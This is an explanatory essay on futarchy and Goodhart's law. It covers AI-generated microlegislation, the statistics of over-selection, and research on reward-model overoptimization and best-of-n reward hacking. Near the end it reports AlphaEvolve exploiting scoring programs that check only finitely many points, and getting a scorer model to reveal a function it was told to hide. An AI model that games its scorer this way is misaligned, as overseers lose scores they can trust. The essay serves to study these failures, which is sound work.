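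Commitment has an advantage because traders may judge a general rule differently from a single deal. One sale of 60% for $1 might barely affect what future investors expect, so it would pass. A ban on all such sales could make the organisation much safer to invest in, so traders might approve the ban even though they would have approved each sale. But a ban has to define redistribution, and nearly every policy makes some people richer relative to others. A proposer with many drafts can look for one that falls just outside the definition. And if any approved proposal can bind later ones, a proposer can include a clause that protects her own transfer from repeal. Hanson's original paper raises a similar concern, that easier commitment would let earlier generations take advantage of later ones.

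### Microlegislation

The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways few people would expect. She studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform, that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments had gone straight into amendments. Amendments were also more likely to pass if the groups behind them had given money to particular senators on the committee.

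*How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2023) describes how AI could produce microlegislation on a large scale. A language model would generate millions of small changes to a bill and predict whether a human reader would notice what each one does. A financial model would then estimate what each change was worth to the client. Finally, a model of the relationships between legislators, lobbyists and donors would work out how to get the best changes passed. The article calls full-scale use of such tools for lobbying strategy theoretical but plausible. However, *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) reports that ChatGPT has already written a law, which a Brazilian municipality passed in 2023 without its legislators knowing that AI had written it.

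A futarchy would make the last step much simpler. The lobbyist would only need to know whether P would stay above the margin, not which senator responds to a donation or a bad news story. That would also remove an obstacle to automation, since Sanders and Schneier expect lobbyists to still need personal access to legislators, which AI can't supply.

The change to the text might not need to be hard to notice. Suppose a point of M corresponds to $10 billion a year in a national economy. The card company adds a clause to the fuel subsidy plan allowing only banks with at least five million prepaid accounts to distribute the payments, and it is the only such bank. If this costs the public $50 million a year, it lowers M by 0.005 points. Even if every trader understood the clause, its effect on the price would be too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. The plan has 1 point of slack, enough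 for 200 clauses of this size. The card company therefore doesn't need to mislead traders, though other proposers might try to.

On its own, the clause would fail because it slightly lowers M, so it has to be attached to a proposal that can pass. In the US Congress, lobbyists use omnibus bills for this, which can run to thousands of pages and which legislators feel they must pass. Sanders and Schneier therefore recommend narrower bills and more time between amendments and votes. In a futarchy, the clause could be attached to any reform with a high P. Requiring separate proposals for separate subjects would help, but it would not exclude the card clause, which is about the same subject as the rest of the plan.

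### What AI drafting does for each proposer

A proposer who maximizes P can produce both of the familiar Goodhart effects without intending to. She may choose a proposal that raises M without benefiting anyone, or one that traders overestimate. AI drafting gives her more proposals of both kinds to choose from, along with more real improvements.

A proposer who maximizes B produces a different Goodhart effect. Her transfers are limited only by how far they lower M, so she selects for harm that the metric leaves out. Suppose a factory owner could gain 4 points from either of two clauses. One would reduce his taxes, which lowers both M and V by 3. The other would let him pollute a river that no agency monitors, which lowers M by 0.5 and V by 5. He chooses the pollution because it leaves him more room to add other clauses. If prices are accurate, the margin guarantees a small gain in M but doesn't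 limit how far V can fall. Such proposals are also harder to pick out, since their P is close to the margin and looks unremarkable.

AI drafting helps the proposer in two ways. He can search for clauses that give him the same benefit but lower M less, so that more of them fit within the same slack. He can also search for better reforms to attach them to. If he finds a reform that raises M by 20 points instead of 10, he can attach transfers that lower it by 19 instead of 9. M still rises by 1, so without competition the public gains nothing from the improvement.

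## How more search changes true welfare

More search can lower true welfare even if proposers have no selfish aims and traders make no mistakes. Here M and V stand for the changes a draft would make to the metric and to true welfare. Suppose that every draft's P equals its M, so that the only remaining gap is between M and V. The draft with the highest M becomes law, and how its V changes as the pool grows depends on how M and V are related across the drafts.

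### Normal errors

Let E be the amount by which the metric overstates a draft's benefit, so that M = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. M then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft has an average M of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Since V and E vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, or 1.09. The best of 10,000 draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so M averages 5.45, and V and E average 2.72 each.

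More search keeps raising true welfare, but it raises the overestimate just as fast. If E has a standard deviation of s, the averages for the winning draft are:

V = m(n) / √(1 + s²)

E = s² × V

When s = 3, the best of 10,000 drafts has an expected M of 12.18, of which 1.22 is true welfare (V) and 10.96 is E. That is only slightly more true welfare than the best of ten drafts has when s = 1.

Nobody loses money on E. The agencies later report that M rose by 12.18, as the traders forecast, and the law looks like a success.

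Anyone who knows s can correct for the overestimate by dividing M by 1 + s². *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since it only takes Bayes' theorem. But dividing every draft's M by the same number doesn't change which draft wins. The correction can change the winner only if s differs between drafts. If half of 10,000 drafts have an s of 1 and the other half an s of 3, the highest M nearly always belongs to a draft from the second half, and that draft's V averages 1.16. Removing the second half before the market opens would raise the winner's average V to 2.60.

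The metric also becomes less reliable for ranking the leading drafts. With s = 1, the correlation between M and V is 0.71 across the whole pool, 0.38 among the top 10% of drafts, and 0.30 among the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the effect benign because V keeps rising.

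### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme values are much rarer in a normal distribution than in a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why this matters for selection. A draft with a high M has a high total of V and E, and it has usually reached that total in the most likely way.

Suppose V and E add up to an M of 8. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a draft is about nine million times as likely to have 4 from each as 8 from E alone. If instead the probability density of each is flat up to 1 and then falls as 1/x⁴, 8 from E alone is 16 times as likely as 4 from each. If only E is heavy-tailed, nearly every draft with a very high M has it because E is high.

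Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. Their main subject is the training of language models, but they also analyse a simpler process that keeps only options scoring above a threshold t. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- V and E are independent, and V has a finite average.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one huge error is usually enough.
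- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of E by more than a linear factor. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(E > t) goes to zero as t grows.

If all of these hold, the average V of the options above the threshold t approaches the average V of all options as t rises. The selected option is then no better on average than a random one, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. A futarchy picks the best of n drafts rather than using a fixed threshold, but enlarging the pool has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

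A small example shows the rise and fall. Suppose the metric is exactly right for 999 drafts in 1,000, and every other draft contains a loophole, a clause that raises M by at least a hundred points without benefiting anyone. The law that makes people pay each other for trivial services is like this, since its drafter can increase the required payments as much as she likes. Loopholes vary so much in size that the draft with the largest one wins, whatever its V. If V has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the winner's average V is m(n) when the pool has no loophole and zero when it has one, so overall it is:

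V = 0.999ⁿ × m(n)

The best of ten drafts has a V of 1.52, and the best of 100 has a V of 2.27. With 1,000 drafts, the pool probably contains a loophole, and V falls to 1.19. With 10,000, it almost certainly contains several, and V is about zero. V is highest when the pool has between 100 and 200 drafts.

A random draft can be much worse than doing nothing. If the average draft lowers true welfare by 2 points, then the best of 10,000 also lowers it by 2 points. The market would adopt that draft with a very high P.

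Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the catastrophic case, and a country could likewise cap its metric. Suppose no draft can score more than 3 points and the country chooses at random among those that reach the cap. Of 10,000 drafts, about 14 honest ones are worth 3 points or more and about ten have loopholes, so the winner's V averages about 1.9 instead of zero. But the cap has to be near what honest drafts achieve. If M runs from 0 to 100 and now stands at 60, a loophole can still raise it by 40 points. A low cap also prevents the country from distinguishing a law worth 3 points from one worth 10. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its designers clipped its reward.

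Hanson's square root of GDP is a milder form of compression, which makes a heavy tail thinner but still leaves it heavy. If the chance that a law inflates GDP by more than x falls as 1/x², the chance that it inflates the square root by more than x falls as 1/x⁴.

The tail of V matters as much as the tail of E. If a few policies are enormously better than the rest, and such policies are more common than equally large errors, then a very high M usually indicates a very good policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a middle case, in which V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. Among drafts with an M above 1, V then averages 0.9 however high M is, so more search doesn't change the average V.

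For errors with a very thick tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, they would narrow the options to about the top half and no further. At 0.99, they would stop at the top 14%. By the same rule, picking the best of 10,000 would require a correlation of 0.999999995. This limit applies to one family of distributions, and the normal example shows that it is far from a general law. Still, it means that a high correlation in ordinary data is weak evidence that intensive search is safe.

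### An unmeasured good

So far, E has been unrelated to V. But the metric may omit something people value, such as free time, and laws that raise the metric may tend to reduce what it omits. Let U be a draft's effect on free time, so that V = M + U. Suppose M has a standard deviation of 1, U has a standard deviation of 3, and their correlation is −0.5. U then changes by −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 points on average for each extra point of M, so V changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points.

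The best of ten drafts raises M by 1.54 and lowers U by 2.31, so V falls by 0.77. The best of 10,000 raises M by 3.85 and lowers U by 5.78, so V falls by 1.93. In both cases, the market correctly picks the draft with the highest M, but a random draft would have been better for V.

Whether more search raises or lowers V depends on a correlation that nobody can observe, because nobody measures U. With these standard deviations, search raises V if the correlation is above −1/3 and lowers it if the correlation is below that. The best of 10,000 drafts raises V by 0.39 at a correlation of −0.3 but lowers it by 0.77 at −0.4.

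Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that stricter selection on M keeps raising V if V and the gap between M and V are both normally distributed and V varies more across drafts than the gap does. This holds however V and the gap are correlated. Here V has a variance of 1 + 9 − 3 = 7 and the gap has a variance of 9, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A metric that leaves out only minor things would meet the variance condition.

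People usually choose a metric because it has tracked welfare in the past, but the effect of more search depends on how the metric correlates with welfare across drafts. That correlation can be negative even if the correlation across countries is positive. For example, richer countries may well have more free time, but among the laws that a legislature might pass, those that raise GDP fastest could be the ones that lengthen the working week.

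The table gives the winning draft's average V for each example. The fourth row shows a version of the loophole example in which drafts with loopholes also lower true welfare by 3 points on average, perhaps because they waste people's time.

| Relation between M and V | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal error, s = 1 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.72 |
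| Normal error, s = 3 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Rare loopholes | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| Rare loopholes that do harm | 1.49 | 1.98 | −0.71 | −3.00 |
| Free time used up | −0.77 | −1.25 | −1.62 | −1.93 |

### What search multiplies

In the rows without loopholes, everything is normal and a single formula covers them:

V = b × m(n) × (standard deviation of M)

Here b is the average change in V for each extra point of M. It is 0.5 in the first row, 0.1 in the second and −0.5 in the last. Going from ten drafts to 10,000 multiplies V by 2.5 in each row, whether V is a gain or a loss. In the free-time example, more search increases the harm, but even the best of ten drafts does harm because the metric is flawed.

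More search can reverse the sign only if b changes somewhere between the middle of the pool and its extremes. In the fourth row, a one-point increase in M corresponds to exactly a one-point increase in V among ordinary drafts, but the drafts with the highest M are harmful. Someone who tested the metric on ten or a hundred drafts would probably find nothing wrong with it.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant named four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, and the names are now common. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, as with normal errors. *Embedded Agency* explains that in extremal Goodhart, optimization leads outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated, and that this form is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. The harmful loopholes are an example. The harmless loopholes are strictly regressional, since their errors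 are independent of V, although the result looks much like extremal Goodhart.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better because they are more informative. Selecting for length produces longer answers but not better ones. Similarly, a country whose metric counts books per household might adopt a law that sends everyone books they don't want. The last type is adversarial Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as people trying to game the chosen proxy, as the factory owner does by polluting an unmonitored river.

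*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if V and E are independent, the selected option is never worse on average than a random one. Without independence, it can be worse, even if the evaluator is unbiased. According to the post, independence will probably fail in practice, because more complicated plans tend to have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. One reader's more basic objection to assuming independence is that some errors don't behave like random noise. For example, smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling mannequins.

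Even errors that look mild can limit how far search raises V if they depend on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normally distributed and errors are normal with an average of zero, but only drafts with V between −1 and 1 have errors. With enough search, the winner comes from that group and its V stays at 1 or below, because a mediocre draft with a large error is more common than an outstanding draft with none.

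Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a worse example, in which V averages 1 and can't fall below zero, and drafts with a low V tend to have very large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average V of the selected drafts falls towards zero. It falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail, the opposite of what we would expect from the independent case. This is because a thinner tail makes large errors rarer, so a draft needs an even lower V to have one. In one version, drafts with an M above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001. If the tail is one power thinner, the average is about 0.000001.

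### When resources are limited

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect b to fall as M rises. In their model, the state of the world is a list of things people value, each of which uses up limited resources. A human gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of these things. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, everything the goal leaves out is at its minimum. If anything left out were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources for something in the goal.

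In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two goals they reward.

A country's resources are limited too, and a metric can't include everything. Early on, a futarchy might raise M by removing waste, which takes away nothing that people value. Once the waste is gone, further gains have to come from something else, and raising M gives no reason to spare what M omits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates this kind of problem to principal–agent models in economics, where paying people for measurable results can lead them to neglect what the payer really wants.

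Some of what the metric omits may be unimportant, so losing all of it isn't necessarily a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for conditions under which the loss becomes arbitrarily large. Their main condition is that, for any level of true utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or lowers true utility below that level.

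Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem predicts a loss only if some omitted good can fall far enough, and in reality that good may reach its minimum before much harm is done. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, even though maximizing a proxy can do harm under those functions too.

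Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best feasible state, some good omitted from the proxy is above its minimum. It implies that maximizing the proxy never leads to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that good at its minimum would be worse than today. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

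For free time, Actual Balance seems very plausible. Few people would give up all their free time for any income the economy could produce. But the argument concerns the long run, as Neth acknowledges, and it doesn't show how quickly things get worse. It also assumes that the optimization reaches the highest possible M. A futarchy chooses from drafts that people or AI systems have written, and the best of 10,000 drafts may be far below that maximum.

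A metric that omits nothing can also fail if it rewards a means as well as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how even a small reward for the means can cause this. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 100 points but takes 100 years, an average of 1 point a year. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each year spent one step short of the goal, waiting there forever averages five times as many points a year. GDP has something of this problem because it counts investment as well as consumption. A law that kept investment permanently high could raise GDP for decades while people consumed little of what they produced.

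### Where the turning point lies

The theory is fairly clear for known distributions. If V and E are independent, the result depends mainly on which has the thicker tail. If they are dependent, V can fall below that of a randomly chosen draft, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which it falls without limit even though E averages zero at every level of V. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that independent errors can waste all the selection effort, but unboundedly bad outcomes require something like a trade-off between the proxy and the goal.

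A government can't tell from these results which case it is in. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and a designer who had one wouldn't need a proxy. The paper is about general-purpose AI, but its argument also applies to futarchy, where no market price measures how far V has diverged from M.

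Maier and colleagues go further and call a harmful outcome a plausible default under continued optimization, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but being unable to see the tail of the error distribution isn't evidence that it is thick. They acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and nobody has estimated the distribution of errors for a national welfare metric. The tail's thickness matters a great deal for a pool of 10,000 drafts, but it may not matter much for a pool of ten, where even the harmful loopholes barely affect the best draft.

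### Many small laws

A futarchy would adopt many proposals over the years, and their effects add up. Suppose drafts don't conflict and every draft with a positive M becomes law. In the free-time example, each draft in the pool adds on average about 0.4 points to M and takes about 0.2 points from V. V would fall by about 2 points with ten drafts and by about 2,000 with 10,000. If only the best of the 10,000 passed, V would fall by 1.93. The slow growth of m(n) limits the damage from a single winner, but not the total damage from a long series of laws.

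Rare loopholes, by contrast, are most dangerous when only one draft can win, because a single loophole then displaces every honest draft. When every draft with a positive M can pass, the 9,990 honest drafts add about 4,000 points to V, and the ten loopholes subtract only 30, even if each does 3 points of harm.

Passing every draft with a positive M from a pool of 10,000 would also lower free time by about 6,000 points. No society has that much free time to lose, so at some point the relation between M and V must change. A two-good example from Neth shows how this can happen without any extreme proposal. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Limited resources restrict society to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. The best state has both at 3.32. Suppose the metric includes only x, and the country starts with both at 3.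 It then passes a series of laws, each of which raises x by about 0.25 and lowers y only as much as the resource limit requires.

| Laws passed | x (in the metric) | y (not in the metric) | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.71 | 6.46 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

All five laws have the same P, about 0.25. The first two use spare resources and are pure improvements. The third does slightly more harm than good, and the fifth destroys all the remaining beauty for the same gain in x as the first. Traders who forecast x perfectly would have no reason to treat the fifth law differently from the others.

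The change in true utility also depends on the starting point. If the country had begun with both goods at 2, true utility would have risen from 4 to 4.25, because there would have been little beauty to lose. Minimal Balance holds in both versions of the example, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

This can happen even if more search never finds a stranger draft, as long as it keeps supplying laws that clear the adoption margin. More search therefore mainly makes it happen faster. Speed matters because the best protection against the later laws is to change the metric in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a human who keeps updating the robot's goal can reach the best state, if the goal always covers the goods with the largest and smallest effect on utility per unit of resources and the robot leaves the other goods alone. Neth objects that this would require measuring every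 good and its contribution to utility, which people use proxies to avoid.

Neth's more modest suggestion is to stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People need only judge whether life is improving, though delayed effects and unrelated events can make even that hard. In the table, utility first falls by 0.04, which nobody would notice, then by 0.46 and then by 1.75. Hanson's veto market could help, since traders who expected the representatives to add beauty to the metric within a year could bet against the third law. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how quickly the laws arrive. If one passes each year, people have a year after the fourth law to notice what they have lost and redefine the metric, but if one passes each week, all five could pass before the representatives next meet to discuss it.

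## How AI systems would search for proposals, and what experiments show

Such laws arrive sooner when proposers can quickly find drafts that clear the adoption margin. AI systems could do most of this searching before the market opens, because language models can already draft laws, forecast events and revise a text in response to a score.

### From a prompt to a submission

Suppose a proposer wants to replace the country's fuel subsidies and will earn a share of P if her plan passes. She gives a language model the current law, the official definition of M, and past proposals with their adopt and reject prices, and asks it for 1,000 drafts.

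A forecasting model then predicts P for each draft. This could be another language model that estimates both prices from the draft, perhaps after extra training on past proposals. It only has to predict how traders would price a policy, not whether the policy would work, and prices appear within days while M takes years to measure. Chen and colleagues cite a three-month tournament in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. But the tournament didn't involve conditional prices, and the small gap between two such prices may be much harder to predict.

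The system keeps the 20 drafts with the highest predicted P. The language model writes ten new versions of each, using the scores and the forecaster's reasons for them. The forecaster scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. After 50 rounds, the forecaster has scored 11,000 drafts, which takes about three hours at one second per draft.

Finally, the proposer submits the best few drafts. If the country allows her only one submission, she sends the top draft, so a cap on submissions doesn't limit how many drafts she can search through.

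The market catches some of the forecaster's mistakes. If the forecaster predicts a P of 9 for a draft that traders price at 1, the draft fails, and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it. But trading doesn't correct mistakes the traders themselves share, and a forecaster trained on past prices will have learned those too. The better it predicts traders, the more precisely the search can select for whatever they overprice. Suppose traders have always been too optimistic about the savings from merging government agencies. The forecaster will give high scores to drafts that merge agencies, and after 50 rounds most of the surviving drafts will probably merge many agencies.

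### Unusual drafts and revised drafts

AI makes drafting easier, so proposers can produce more drafts. They can also produce drafts that no person would write, and revise each draft many times in response to its score. Unusual drafts and revision can matter more than the number of drafts, because the best of n independent drafts improves slowly as n grows.

Unusual drafts make the pool more varied, which helps if the forecaster can judge them, but it may not be able to. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image model that learned to associate insects with foliage and so may fail to recognise them against other backgrounds. Similarly, a forecaster that has seen only proposals by human drafters might learn that a long list of safeguards goes with a high price, because careful people write long lists. It might then overprice a proposal from an AI system, which can add a long list without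 taking the same care.

Even a few such drafts can get the top score most of the time. Suppose a pool has 990 ordinary drafts and ten unusual ones, and in both groups P averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for ordinary drafts and 4 points for unusual ones. An unusual draft then gets the top score nearly nine times in ten. When it does, its P averages about 0.4, while the P of the top-scoring ordinary draft averages 2.9. Traders would reject many of these unusual drafts, so most of the harm would fall on the proposer, unless the traders made the same mistakes as her forecaster.

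Revision can raise a proposal's score a lot with few drafts. Suppose the scores of independent drafts have a standard deviation of σ, and a language model writes ten variants of an average draft. The variants' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5σ and are on average 0.25σ lower than the original's, because most changes to a text don't improve it. The best of the ten is about 0.52σ better than the original. If the model then revises that one in the same way, and continues for ten rounds in total, the score rises by about 5.2σ after 100 drafts. The best of a million independent drafts would score only 4.86σ above the average.

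Real improvements would eventually run out, so the gain per round can't stay constant. Revision also takes drafts further from anything the forecaster has learned to judge. After ten rounds of revision, a draft may not resemble any in the original pool, whereas the best of 100 independent drafts is an unusually good example of an ordinary draft.

### Selecting the best of n

Experiments on language models have much the same structure as private screening. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then generate n answers to a question and keep the one the model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured in 2022 how this affects the quality of the chosen answer.

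Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so Gao and his colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned to predict its labels. The researchers then let a proxy choose the best of n answers and looked up the gold score of its choice. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, following the formula:

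gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the chosen answers from the ones the language model usually gives. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero when n is 1. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly its curve then bends downward.

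Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration. The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. At that point ln n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25, so ln n is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400.

| Drafts (n) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gold score falls slowly after its peak. The best of a million drafts is still better than the best of ten, and the score doesn't return to zero until n reaches about 200 billion. Heavy-tailed errors can cause a much sharper collapse. However, the proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who saw only that score would have no reason to stop at 1,400 drafts.

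Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results at n = 60,000. They attribute the downward bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores bent down less.

Proxies of every size did little better than chance until they had been trained on about 2,000 comparisons. MetaDAO's 96 decided proposals can be paired in 4,560 ways, but these pairs contain far less information than 4,560 independent comparisons would. So a forecaster for a young futarchy would have to rely mostly on what its underlying language model had learned in earlier training.

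A more capable drafter didn't make the problem worse. When the researchers replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gap between the proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same. But they tested only those two sizes, and both models are small by current standards.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also studied reinforcement learning, which resembles revision more closely than best-of-n selection does. Each training step builds on the last, so changes accumulate, and d, the distance from the starting model, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion drafts to reach a d of 5, because d² grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning did less damage at a given d, and its gold score peaked at a higher level. Revision may therefore find better drafts than selection alone,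 but it can also go much further past the peak.

### Best-of-n since 2025

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As n grew, the predicted scores of the chosen answers kept rising, but eventually fewer of those answers were correct. A maths answer is either right or wrong, so the decline wasn't an artefact of using another reward model as the truth.

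Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any selection method can do with an imperfect scorer. Suppose answers have a true quality between 0 and 1, and the best type of answer makes up one in 10,000 of those the language model gives. In the worst case, every method falls short of the best type by at least:

¼ × √(10,000 × mean squared error)

A scorer that is exactly right about 9,999 answers in 10,000 and off by 1 on the remaining one has a mean squared error of 0.0001, which is excellent by almost any ordinary test. The limit is still 0.25, a quarter of the scale, because the rare errors may fall on the answers that matter.

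More training data improves the scorer, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest average gold score a proxy achieved for any number of answers rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern persisted with enough added noise to change a third of the labels.

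Their theoretical model helps explain why. It treats the quality of answers as independent normal draws with a standard deviation of σ, much like the simple model of search in a futarchy. If c is the number of comparisons, and all the answers in them are candidates for the current question, no method can gain more than:

σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2c))

The ceiling is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula without the square root fitted the experimental results almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its flatness.

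Aouad and colleagues also derive how much search a given amount of data can support. They recommend that d² grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since d² is close to ln n − 1 when the number of drafts, n, is large, the number of drafts should grow roughly in proportion to the comparisons. In a futarchy, drafts would tend to grow faster than the data, because cheaper AI lets proposers produce more drafts quickly, while new market prices arrive only as fast as people can trade on new proposals.

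Several groups have looked for ways to search more without lowering true performance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which pushing an imperfect score too far must lower true performance. It proposes hedging, which means adjusting how strongly the selection favours high scores, and this did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n selection. Hedging may work less well elsewhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a version on robot-control models, choosing randomly among 75 candidate actions but favouring those with higher scores. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the improvement as modest.

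Another remedy is to distrust unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model to match the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the match is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. Performance then kept improving as n grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n selection it rose and then fell. Huang and colleagues propose a method that is also pessimistic about answers the scorer can't judge well, and they prove that more search doesn't worsen its performance.

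A proposer has good reason to use such methods against her own forecaster's errors, because a draft that traders reject earns her nothing. She has no reason to use them against errors that traders also make, since those raise her reward. A public body could penalise unfamiliarity in everyone's drafts, but it would then also penalise good policies for being new. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes the same criticism of a more conservative method, which rules out better answers that are only slightly unusual.

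### AlphaEvolve

In all these experiments, the scorer was a model that had learned to predict something. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, instead uses scoring programs written by people. It starts with a few simple computer programs. A language model writes modified versions of the better ones, the scoring program runs and scores each version, and the highest-scoring versions go into the next round. A proposer screening proposals privately would use the same loop, but with a forecast in place of the calculated score.

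*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on it for several. One problem was to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had failed to find an example in months of attempts. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after its users suggested that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetrical.

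The study supports the view that revision and variety matter more than the number of drafts. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models and gives them richer feedback, needs only thousands. It can also write programs that do their own searching, so one request to the language model can lead to millions of tests that each take little compute. A proposer could likewise write a program to search over the numbers in a law, such as tax thresholds. Runs that used only the most capable language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models' worse ideas added variety.

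According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve is best at finding solutions that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find. It is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. If this carries over to policy, AI search would mostly produce neglected combinations of familiar measures, and there may be many useful ones.

But AlphaEvolve also found flaws in the scoring, which the study calls a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. A scoring program that checks only a finite number of points will accept a function that is positive at each of them and negative in between. An agency that samples a river at the same ten places every year has a similar weakness.

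Scores that language models produce are even easier to exploit. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given it. The model was told not to reveal the function, but certain questions sometimes got it to do so, and soon the highest-scoring programs were those that extracted the function this way fastest. The researchers stopped this by allowing the model to answer only yes or no.

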